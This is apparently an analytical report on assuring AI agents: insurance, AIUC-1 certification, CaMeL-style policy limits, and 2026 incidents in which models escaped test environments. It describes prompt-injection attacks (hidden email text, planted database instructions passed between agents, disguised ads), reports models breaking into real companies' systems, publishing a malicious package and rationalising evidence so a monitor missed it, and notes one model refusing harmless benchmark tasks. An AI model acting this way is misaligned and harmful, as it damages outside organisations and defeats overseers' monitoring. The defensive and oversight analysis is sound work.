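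According to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), the ElevenLabs policy covers data leaks and financial loss from hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. If the shop's supplier had a policy with the same terms, it might not cover the hostile email incident. The agent leaked nothing, and it arguably invented nothing, since it relied on a sentence that a customer had hidden in the email. The shop would also need to know whether the policy pays the shop or only covers the supplier against lawsuits.

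The policy limit affects the insurer's incentive to prevent losses as well as the payout. Neely reports AIUC's premise that a $20 coding agent can cause $200 million of damage. An insurer whose policy stops at $5 million has a strong interest in preventing the first $5 million of that loss but no direct interest in preventing the rest. It has reason to focus its tests on frequent, moderate losses, while a buyer may worry more about a rare disaster. No limits or exclusions seem to be public for ElevenLabs, so outsiders can't judge how much this matters in its case.

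AIUC may also bear less of the loss than its name suggests. It works with existing insurers, and traditional insurers back the ElevenLabs policy, according to TBPN Digest. AIUC's own loss from a failure would depend on how it shares premiums and claims with those insurers.

Suppose, for illustration, that AIUC earned only commission. The insurer has 40 policies at £50,000 each, and gives AIUC 15% of the premiums plus 5% if claims stay low. In a good year AIUC earns £400,000. In a terrible year, when the insurer pays out £10 million, AIUC loses the bonus and still earns £300,000. Losing a quarter of its income would hurt, and the insurer might end the partnership, so AIUC would still have a reason to test carefully, though a much weaker one than the insurer has.

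AIUC also profits when more companies get certified. It writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and arranges the insurance. Zeltser considers these incentives the most important question about the scheme, and cites the security commentator Zack Korman, who sees a conflict of interest at every step. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when agencies took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings. TBPN Digest, summarising an interview with AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, says the standard was partly modelled on Moody's credit ratings.

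AIUC's founders reply that the rating agencies had nothing to lose from a bad rating, while AIUC would lose money directly from losses on certified agents. That would be a real difference, but its size depends on how much of each claim AIUC pays rather than the insurers behind it. The reply would be more convincing if every certificate came with insurance and AIUC had to pay a fixed share of each claim.

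Even an insurer with every reason to price the risk correctly has little data to work from. TBPN Digest calls the ElevenLabs policy the first for an AI agent, so in December 2026 the claims history for such policies was less than a year old. If an insurer again has 40 independent policies, each with a 2% chance of a large claim in a year, the chance of a year without one is 0.98^40, or about 45%. If the true risk is 4%, the chance is still about 20%. A first year without a large claim would therefore be very weak evidence about whether the insurer should double its prices. Until claims build up, the insurer has to base its prices mainly on the tests, even though the prices were supposed to show whether the tests were any good.

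The policies may not be independent either. Many agents run on the same few models, so one new attack could produce dozens of claims in a week. AIUC has warned the Financial Stability Board of a similar problem in its own field, where reliance on a few assurance providers or testing methods can cause "correlated false confidence". If AIUC's tests miss a type of failure, every agent it certifies may be prone to it.

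Companies that hold the certificate have also helped write the standard. AI Era lists ElevenLabs as both a technical contributor and the first certified voice company. AIUC added controls for voice agents in January 2026, according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*, a vendor's guide. Standards bodies routinely rely on industry experts, and a company that builds voice agents knows how they fail. Even so, ElevenLabs' certificate is weaker evidence than one held by a company that did not help write the standard.

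### AIUC-1 beside SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001

| Question | SOC 2 Type II | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did somebody check? | Controls the company listed, through documents and samples | The company's system for managing AI | Controls on a chosen agent, and how that agent behaves in tests |
| Who checked it, and who paid? | An accounting firm the company hires | A certification body the company hires | An auditor the company hires, and AIUC, which also certifies and arranges insurance |
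| How long does it hold? | It describes a past period of some months | Three years, with surveillance audits | One year, with tests at least every three months |
| Which failures stay uncovered? | Any for which the company listed no control | Bad behaviour that a well-run process fails to find | Attacks nobody tried, overgenerous refunds within the limits, and changes between tests |

AIUC-1 clearly does best on what gets checked. Its requirements address all five of the shop's failures, though unevenly. For example, a supplier must log the agent's inputs, processing steps and outputs, which would preserve the hostile email. But logging the full chain of tool calls, approvals and handovers to other agents is optional, and so is making changes to the log detectable. AIUC also advises investigators to rely on such records and to treat a model's account of its own reasoning as unverified. That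 is more cautious than the May guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, who want the reasoning recorded too.

AIUC-1's checks are arguably less independent than those of the older schemes. A SOC 2 auditor doesn't write the criteria or arrange insurance for the client. Separating those roles doesn't guarantee an honest result, as the allegations against Delve suggest, but it means more people would have to miss or accept a dishonest one.

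The certificates also complement each other. A SOC 2 auditor samples for former employees who still have working logins, which an AIUC-1 tester might never discover. Zeltser advises buyers to check for ISO/IEC 42001 alongside AIUC-1, because AIUC-1 covers the agent and ISO/IEC 42001 covers the management around it. Fieldguide holds all three. Zeltser also advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly test results, since the AIUC-1 certificate reflects only the annual audit.

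### Whether certified agents fail less often

There seems to be no independent evidence that certified agents fail less often than uncertified ones. No published study compares their incidents, insurance claims or attack success rates. This is unsurprising for a young scheme, and it counts no more against AIUC-1 than against its rivals. Copilot's clean ISO/IEC 42001 audit, for example, didn't establish how often Copilot fails.

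Simply comparing certified agents with uncertified ones could also mislead. Companies that volunteer for quarterly attacks are probably more careful than average, so their agents might fail less often even if the certificate had no effect. A better study would have an outside team attack the same agents before and after certification, using the same adaptive attacker and the same number of attempts. The team would also test similar agents whose makers never applied, at the same two times.

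AIUC is best placed to provide some of this evidence because it tests each certified agent several times a year. If it published attack success rates by quarter, with the model version and the attacker's budget, buyers could see whether agents improve after they enter the scheme and how much worse they get after an update. Suppliers might object to having their failures published, and attackers could use the results to pick a target. AIUC could avoid most of these problems by publishing averages across all certified agents.

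## CaMeL and fixed permissions: limits enforced by design

A test result, including one behind an AIUC-1 certificate, measures how often an agent gave in to the attacks tried in testing. A supplier can also build the software around the model so that certain bad actions can't happen, whatever the model does. For example, the payment system could reject any refund above the price of the order. If the software works, that limit holds even against a cleverer attacker, whereas an agent that refused 5,000 hostile emails in testing might not refuse a more sophisticated one.

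The main research proposal for enforcing limits by design is CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025. Amazon sells a simpler check on tool calls, and Meta has published a rule for deciding which agents need a person's approval.

### How CaMeL turns a request into a program

CaMeL builds on a design that Willison proposed in 2023, which uses two language models. The planning model controls the tools and never receives text from strangers. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads that text instead.

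Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, goes through an example from the CaMeL paper. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. The document's name and Bob's address are in the meeting notes. CaMeL would handle the request in four steps:

1. The planning model receives the request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program finds the notes, extracts the name and address, fetches the document and sends it.
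2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. When a line depends on understanding the notes, the interpreter passes them to the quarantined model, which returns only values, such as an address. The planning model never receives those values.
3. The interpreter labels each value with where it came from and who may read it. It also tracks which values it computed from which others, so the address keeps its link to the notes.
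4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a Python function that examines the call, its details and their labels, and then allows or denies it. A policy for email might allow only recipients the user trusts, and ask the user about anyone else.

Suppose an attacker has written in the notes that the assistant should email every file to a stranger. The program has no such step, and the notes can't add one. The attacker might still get the quarantined model to return the stranger's address as Bob's. Willison's original design would have sent the document to that address. CaMeL stops at the fourth step because the address came from the notes and the user hasn't approved it.

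### What the guarantee assumes

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls the first protection control-flow integrity. Untrusted data can influence which branch of the program runs, but it can't add a tool call that the program doesn't contain. The policies provide the second protection, which covers the data that goes into each call.

CaMeL and fixed permissions both assume that the request is honest. Tallam and Miller (2025) object in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that an attacker could use phishing to get a malicious request into an employee's own message. The assumption matters even more for the refund agent, because a stranger writes every request it receives.

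The interpreter also has to track labels correctly, and *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) identifies cases where it doesn't. CaMeL updates a value's label when a line of the program changes the value, but a program can also reveal a secret by leaving a value unchanged. For example, it might set "rich" to true at the start and change it to false only if the bank balance is low. If the balance is high, "rich" never changes, so CaMeL still treats it as public even though it now reveals that the balance is high. An outsider who can't influence the planning model would probably struggle to get such a program written, so this gap may weaken CaMeL's claim to a guarantee more than it adds to a shop's losses. Garby and colleagues built an alternative and proved its tracking sound in the proof-checking language Lean. Their agent resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs on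 AgentDojo's banking tasks.

CaMeL also assumes a single agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked them to send a summary of job applicants on Slack. One agent read the applicant database, a second coordinated, and a third sent messages. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address. The first two agents treated this instruction as data. But the coordinator put the summary, which contained the instruction, into its request to the third agent. That agent's planning model trusted the whole request and added the email to its plan.

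The shop could create the same vulnerability if it followed the Australian Signals Directorate's suggestion to separate the agent that reads emails from the one that pays. Peters-Gill and colleagues prevent it by making agents pass instructions and data through separate channels, with an interpreter that keeps data out of the instructions.

### The cost in completed tasks

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured how CaMeL affects task completion and attack success on a version of AgentDojo that divides each set of tools among several agents. The table shows results without CaMeL and with CaMeL in each agent separately. Completion rates come from 97 tasks without an attack, and attack success rates come from 949 attacked tasks.

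| Model | Tasks completed, no CaMeL | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Attack success, no CaMeL | Attack success, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 2.1% | 0.0% |

Fable 5 often refused harmless tasks, perhaps because the benchmark looks like an attack. On the 45 tasks without refusals, its completion rate fell only from 91.1% to 84.4%. All the attacks that still worked under CaMeL crossed from one agent to another, and none worked after the researchers separated the channels.

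Most of the failures occurred because the planning model had to write the whole program before any data was read. If a customer's email mentions that a toaster is broken too, an ordinary agent can look up a second order, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already allowed for a second item. GPT-5.5 lost about 13 percentage points and GPT-4.1 about 40, so better planners seem to lose fewer tasks.

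These runs had no security policies switched on, so they measure only the performance lost to the first protection. Garby and colleagues report that enabling CaMeL's policies halved its completion rate on the banking tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reran an adapted CaMeL on the original AgentDojo. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. Tallam and Miller cite an early completion rate of 67% for CaMeL. These studies used different set-ups, so a buyer would learn more from a trial on its own tasks than from these figures.

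GPT-5.5 lost 13 points with CaMeL and gained no measurable protection, since none of the benchmark's attacks had worked without it. CaMeL may still be worth using because real attackers aren't limited to those attacks, and it is meant to withstand adaptive attackers like the one Kurakin and colleagues built. The case for it still rests more on its design than on experiments. According to *guardscope* (2026), the only published adaptive test of a policy-based monitor covered a different system, Progent, which withstood the single attack template used.

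The performance loss is greater for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), these agents kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models. Their programs averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five and four on AgentDojo, because the planner had to prepare for every screen that might appear. Shumailov, who helped write the CaMeL paper and now works at AI Sequrity Company, co-wrote both this study and *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, so some of the follow-up work comes from people with a stake in the approach.

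### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) requires much less engineering. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within one session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three shouldn't act without a person's approval or "another reliable means of validation". Meta reasons that a serious attack needs hostile text to get in, something valuable to reach, and a way to act on it, so removing any one of these stops the attack.

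The refund agent has all three properties. The shop could remove the untrusted input by replacing emails with a form of fixed choices, but that would be roughly the same as its original web form. It could take away the agent's access to the order database and payment system, but then the agent could only explain the returns policy. Or it could let the agent draft refunds for a clerk to approve. This last option is the most useful, but the clerk still has to review every refund.

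Meta's rule allows other means of validation, which could include a software check. Software can reliably check that the order belongs to the customer and that the amount matches the price, but it can't tell whether the jug is cracked. A supplier that claims to follow the rule because its agent has a refund cap has validated only part of the refund decision. Meta also warns that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges.

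### The refund agent under fixed limits

To use CaMeL, the shop has to decide whose request goes to the planning model. If the customer's email counts as the request, the attacker gets to write the plan. The shop should therefore supply the request itself, such as "handle this email under our returns policy", and treat the email as untrusted data. The program might look like this:

```
email = read_email(id)
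claim = quarantined_model("order number and fault", email)
order = look_up(claim.order_number)
if claim.fault == "damaged":
    refund(order, order.price)
```

White text asking for a refund on every order does nothing here, because the program can pay only once and takes the amount from the database. But according to Tallam and Miller, CaMeL by default rejects any tool call whose details depend on untrusted data. The order number always comes from the customer's email, so that default would block every refund. The shop would have to write an exception into the refund tool's policy, such as accepting the number if the order belongs to the sender and has not yet been refunded.

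The refund agent's request hardly changes from one email to the next, so a developer might as well write the program once. This would resemble the fixed workflow that the Data Protection Report recommends, with a language model used only for reading. CaMeL is more useful for an office assistant whose user asks for something different each time. For the refund agent, a policy check at each tool call provides much of the benefit.

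Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells such a check. Its gateway intercepts an agent's tool calls and checks each one against the customer's policies before allowing it. The sample policy in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore adds quality evaluations and policy controls* lets a user with the refund role process refunds only below $200. The service has been generally available since 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026).

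The policy works the same way whichever model the agent uses. If the shop's supplier switches models in May, the refund cap the shop tested in March still applies. But the sample policy doesn't compare the refund with the price, so it would allow a $199 refund on a $20 toaster. It also doesn't limit how many refunds the agent can make.

AWS's *Temporal policies* describes rules that depend on earlier actions, such as a limit on a running total. If the shop caps all refunds at £1,000 a day, an attacker who finds an email that works can take at most £3,000 in three days, however good the attack is. Attack trials can't establish a bound like that, no matter how many the shop runs.

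But the shop could easily set this up wrongly. AWS counts the total within a session, and the software that calls the gateway chooses the session. If the shop opens a new session for each email, the total restarts from zero each time and the limit never takes effect. Updating one of these policies also ends the open sessions, so an edit at noon would restart the day's count. The limit can also delay legitimate refunds. If these average £860 a day, an attacker who takes £500 in the morning will leave some customers waiting until the next day.

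### What an auditor could inspect

An auditor could start by reading the policies in full, since they are short, and then check who can change them and whether the gateway is enforcing them. It may not be, because AWS also offers a mode, meant for trials, that only records what a policy would have decided, and somebody could easily forget to switch it off.

The auditor could then request refunds of $199 and $200 and confirm that the gateway allows only the first. These two tests would be much stronger evidence than two emails sent to a language model, because the gateway compares numbers and returns the same result each time.

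The gateway checks only the calls that pass through it. If a developer left the old password for the payment system where the agent can find it, the agent could pay customers directly. OpenAI notes that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions the company has authorised. An auditor could look for a bypass by comparing the payment system's records with the gateway's log. If the payment system shows 1,412 refunds by the agent and the log shows 1,409 approvals, three refunds bypassed the gateway. AWS promises a record of every policy evaluation (*Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy*, 2026), so the log should be complete enough for this comparison. Koch and Wellbrock propose a minimum set of evidence for every action that changes something, and cite work arguing that users may need proof that a safeguard ran.

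With CaMeL, the auditor could also read the program behind each action. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a step that checks every path through the program before any tool runs. The shop could use this step to enforce a rule that no refund happens before an order lookup. The check treats every loop as if it could run any number of times, so it will sometimes reject a safe program.

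A SOC 2 auditor could do most of this work without knowing how to attack a language model, if the supplier has listed the cap as one of its controls. The findings would remain valid if the model changes, but not if somebody edits the policies, adds a tool or opens another route to the payment system.

### Wrong policies and tired approvers

Fixed limits depend on well-written rules. The CaMeL paper acknowledges that users have to specify and maintain security policies, and that prompt injection is "not fully solved". Tallam and Miller expect that in large organisations, hundreds of tools would each need a policy, and the rules would become duplicated and inconsistent.

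AWS lets customers describe a rule in plain English, then translates it into policy code and uses automated reasoning to flag rules that are too permissive or can never apply. This should catch some errors. But if a manager types £2,000 instead of £200, the rule is still valid, and the software can't check it against what the manager intended.

When a policy can't decide, CaMeL can ask the user, which brings back the problem of people who approve everything. Willison notes that the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing attack while jet-lagged, so expertise is little protection. Tallam and Miller suggest saving approvals for riskier actions. Reading a calendar would need no approval, moving a file might need a quick confirmation, and payments would need the strictest approval. This would help an office assistant a good deal but do little for the refund agent, because every refund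 is a payment.

Tallam and Miller point out that CaMeL doesn't inspect an agent's final text, so a hidden instruction can reach a person through a summary. A clerk who reads "a supervisor has inspected the jug" in the agent's summary may believe it when deciding whether to approve the request. The shop should show the clerk the order record and the original email, with any hidden text made visible.

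### Harm within the limits

Some harmful actions comply with every policy. In the program above, hidden text could still cause the quarantined model to label an undamaged jug as damaged, and the program would then take the refund branch. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one of their attacks, they disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice. The agent's program already included a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's site.

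*guardscope* lists other attacks in which an agent stays within its authority, including one that extracts information from refusals. Someone could find the shop's refund cap by filing claims for steadily larger amounts until one is refused.

Fixed limits also don't stop an agent from refunding everyone who complains, so the shop still has to find out how often it pays refunds it shouldn't. A clerk could decide a sample of cases again without seeing the agent's answers. For example, if the staff would have refunded only half of the complaints and the agent refunded them all, a clerk who reviewed 50 refunds would disagree with about 25.

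## Agents that broke out of tests in 2026: incident practices and outside assessors

A limit on what an agent can do protects people only if it is in place. In the summer of 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their models had got out of test environments and into the systems of real organisations. In the four cases Anthropic found in its own testing, the company and its testing partner both believed the environment had no internet connection, but it had one. The shop's refund agent could well run on one of these companies' models.

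### What happened in the tests

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic then reviewed records of 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which a Claude model had got into someone else's systems (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). A wider search in August found another such run, from January.

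All seven runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The prompts told the models they had no internet access.

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the exercise's invented target, and got into its database.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
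- An unreleased research model broke into a company's web application, then worked out that the target was real and stopped.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task.

Anthropic was at first able to reach two of the three organisations in the July report, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

The UK AI Security Institute had a separate incident with Mythos 5, which it had deliberately given internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

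Meta and Google had similar cases. CNN reported Meta's in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026), and The Indian Express reported Google's in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026). Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that many of the companies' researchers think hundreds or even thousands of escapes may have happened over the summer.

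### A model that explained away the evidence

In July, Anthropic judged its incidents to be closer to an operational failure than a model failure, as the models had apparently mistaken the real internet for part of the exercise. It largely withdrew that judgement in September. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic concedes that it relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

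Anthropic's researchers restarted the Mythos 5 run from various points and edited the evidence the model saw. When they made it clearer that the target was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but acted much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. They also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 single outputs from the run, without the preceding history, and these copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concludes that the model's reasoning was biased, because it interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and that it pursued the task recklessly.

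Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. None of the original prompts had specified which systems were in scope, so a sentence or two stating the scope might have prevented the incident that Anthropic initially considered the most damaging.

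Six bad runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. At that rate, a tester who tried 5,000 runs would have had about an 81% chance of seeing nothing wrong. But Anthropic later built a simulated exercise with no legitimate solution, and Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33% of runs. These rates probably overstate how often this would happen in ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour and the models correctly judged that they were in a simulation. Even so, the results are consistent with Gray Swan's hacking exercise, in which Beam mostly broke the rules when it couldn't finish honestly.

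Anthropic's account of training Mythos 5 suggests that a certified process might not catch a training mistake. The company trained two versions of the model. One practised on impossible tasks and was rewarded only for accepting failure. The other skipped those exercises and also learned to ask fewer unnecessary questions. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic chose it. Anthropic now thinks that removing the exercises was a mistake. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would presumably not have objected to the decision, because Anthropic had compared two candidates, had test results and had a sensible reason for its choice.

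### What an ordinary security audit could have caught

Security auditors know how to find faults like the open internet connection, for example by trying to load an outside website from one of the test machines. Anthropic's July report lists similar measures that Anthropic or its partner could have taken, such as validating every internet path before the tests and watching the logs in real time. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, published by the security company Sophos, McKerchar likewise concludes from the OpenAI and Anthropic cases that long-established security fundamentals still determine the outcome.

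A SOC 2 auditor might never have looked at those machines, though. The audit covers a company's commitments to its customers, and the machines were separate from customer data. The people harmed were outsiders to whom Anthropic had made no commitments. Anthropic also admits that a test range full of invented companies can look low-risk, which would have made it easy to leave out of an audit's scope.

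| Incident | How the model reached outside systems | What an ordinary audit could have found |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's four cases | An internet connection nobody knew about | The connection, if the test machines were in scope |
| UK AI Security Institute | Internet access granted on purpose | No error, since the set-up matched the plan |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | A previously unknown software flaw | Probably not the flaw, but perhaps weak monitoring |

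An audit of settings would not have revealed the biased reasoning. Anthropic's pre-release tests did not reveal it either, because the company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that could not be solved within its scope and that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

Confirming that a monitor is in use does not show that it works. Anthropic ran one of its monitors, built on a Claude model, over the Mythos 5 transcript. It flagged only about 1% of the actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. In the research model's case, the monitor would probably have missed the attack if the model had not written that it had caused harm. A careful company would therefore have its monitor judge the actions both with and without the reasoning. An auditor who checked only that a monitor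 was running and that someone read its alerts would have passed the version that missed the worst case.

### The ten practices of October 2026

In October, the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA (the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) responded with *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). "Super intelligence" is again the government's term for AI. The practices are voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though they may also apply to deployers. In its press release, however, NSA (2026) strongly encourages all organisations that use AI to adopt them.

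The last column of the table applies them to the refund agent.

| Stage | Practices | At the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Staff readiness | Restrict the agent's tools and rehearse switching it off |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity; 4. Checking and securing the monitors | Set an alert for unusual refund totals and test that it works |
| Respond | 5. Evidence; 6. Shutting down undesired activity | Save the emails and tool calls, then revoke the agent's credentials |
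| Recover | 7. Stronger containment before resuming | Test the refund cap before switching the agent back on |
| Report | 8. Affected parties; 9. Government; 10. The public | Contact the customers whose accounts were involved |

The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's explicit or implicit limits. "Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become such an incident but didn't.

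Under this definition, if hidden text in an email makes the agent pay a refund, the shop would treat that as an ordinary cybersecurity incident and not primarily as a control incident, because an attacker instructed the agent. An agent that exceeds its task with no attacker involved fits the definition much better, and the agencies list unauthorised financial transactions among their examples. Covering such cases is useful because NIST's planned control overlays may not cover an agent that grants refunds too freely. But if the shop told the agent to keep customers happy, somebody would still have to decide whether refunding everyone broke an implicit policy or followed a bad instruction.

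The practices build on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general guide to managing security risk, and refer to its numbered outcomes throughout. Under the first practice, the agencies list ten technical measures. They cite existing security guidance for nine of them, including least privilege, a strict list of permitted network connections and a way to stop an agent quickly. They cite none for the tenth, which is to give agents instructions that clearly identify the scope of the task and any restrictions. Anthropic's prompts had failed to do this. The generic guidance therefore already covered most of what these agents needed, but companies hadn't applied it to test environments.

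Johnson says the agencies also caution against relying only on other AI systems to restrain a model under test. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Congress in October that such reliance had become standard industry practice because there is too much data for people to read. The case in which a monitor accepted Mythos 5's claims is a good reason to follow the agencies' advice.

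### Companies hit by somebody else's test

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the practices leave victims "dangerously exposed". The agencies do tell developers to set up channels for affected outsiders to report incidents, and to coordinate with those outsiders afterwards. But the practices are voluntary, so a company that an agent has broken into can't require the developer to do either.

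The earliest of Anthropic's first three incidents dated from April, and Anthropic notified the companies on 27 July, three days after identifying what had happened. Anthropic acted quickly once it knew, but an affected company could have gone three months without learning that an outsider had its credentials. The delay for the January incident was about seven months.

NIST seems to accept that responsibilities are unclear. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports on a May event with more than 400 participants and lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work. NIST also plans to update its general guide to incident response.

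Until then, potential victims have to prepare themselves. In a readiness checklist, the security training organisation SANS asks companies whether their response plan covers a breach caused by a vendor's internal test, including whom to call, what to request and what they would owe their own customers. The shop could probably answer this in an afternoon, but few small firms will have considered the question.

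### Assurance by reasoned argument

SOC 2 and ISO auditors check a company against a list of criteria or requirements. Nobody has a list that would establish that the most advanced models are safe, so some developers instead explain why they consider a risk acceptable, with evidence for each step of the argument. Outsiders then look for a step that fails.

A supplier could do this for the refund agent. It might argue that losses from hostile emails are tolerable because no refund can exceed the price of the order, total refunds can't exceed £1,000 a day, and a clerk reviews a sample every evening. An outsider might then discover that the daily total resets with every email. The £1,000 limit wouldn't hold, and the shop could lose far more than the supplier claimed before the clerk saw anything.

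Anthropic tried the method in 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". The company published the report with an internal review and one by METR.

The August 2026 successor, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), divides the argument about misalignment into eight claims. Misalignment here means that a model acts against its developer's intentions. Some of the claims are about the models, for example that they are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities or severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. Others are about what would happen if they did, for example that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. The report also lists ways the argument could be wrong, including that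 models may detect tests more often than Anthropic believes, which would weaken several of the claims.

### Where METR agreed and what it found inadequate

On 20 October, METR published its review of that argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Unlike Anthropic's own researchers after the test incidents, they did not rerun models or search transcripts.

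The outside assessors' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. But they thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

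A certificate can't easily express a verdict like this. A pass-or-fail scheme would have to record that the risk was low, and a buyer wouldn't learn that the assessors doubted much of the reasoning. The assessors' reason for agreeing that the risk was low also limits how long anyone should rely on their verdict. If the models were safe mainly because they weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, each stronger model weakens the conclusion, even if Anthropic's safeguards stay the same. The August report covers models only up to 15 July.

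METR has also disagreed with Anthropic on other points. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February 2026 edition, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in November 2026, again accepted that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed one of the company's early warning thresholds.

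These disagreements are some evidence of independence, but critics aren't satisfied. SE Gyges (2026) answers "No" in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit, that METR is short of staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The last point is the hardest to answer, because even an honest reviewer can lose its access.

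### Access and publication rights

Five days before METR's October review came out, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it would give a METR team access much like an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members, with company equipment and workspace. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors.

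| Arrangement | What assessors can see | What the company can do to their findings |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of Anthropic | The internal risk report | Veto publication or redact any part, though Anthropic did neither |
| METR's team at Anthropic | Internal tools and information, roughly as an employee would | Require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, with no veto |
| OpenAI's four assessors | What falls within each one's agreed scope | Redact confidential information and ask for delays |

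As written, the terms give METR a stronger position at Anthropic than assessors have at OpenAI. Anthropic may redact material including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, and METR may tell the public whether it thinks a redaction was justified. OpenAI's power to redact "confidential information" sounds broader, and a delay can matter a good deal when models change every few months. But OpenAI has four assessors with different specialities, while Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

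Redaction limits what readers can check, even when the company can't change the conclusion. In November, METR published a separate assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that this evidence could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but readers then have to trust METR's judgement on evidence they can't examine.

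Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, said that an assessor's expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Anthropic and Hugging Face are in early discussions about Hugging Face becoming an evaluator. Hugging Face, the victim of the OpenAI escape, would then assess the models of an OpenAI competitor. Johnson reports that other critics would prefer established cybersecurity firms to small nonprofits.

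### Auditors by 31 December and a possible European investigation

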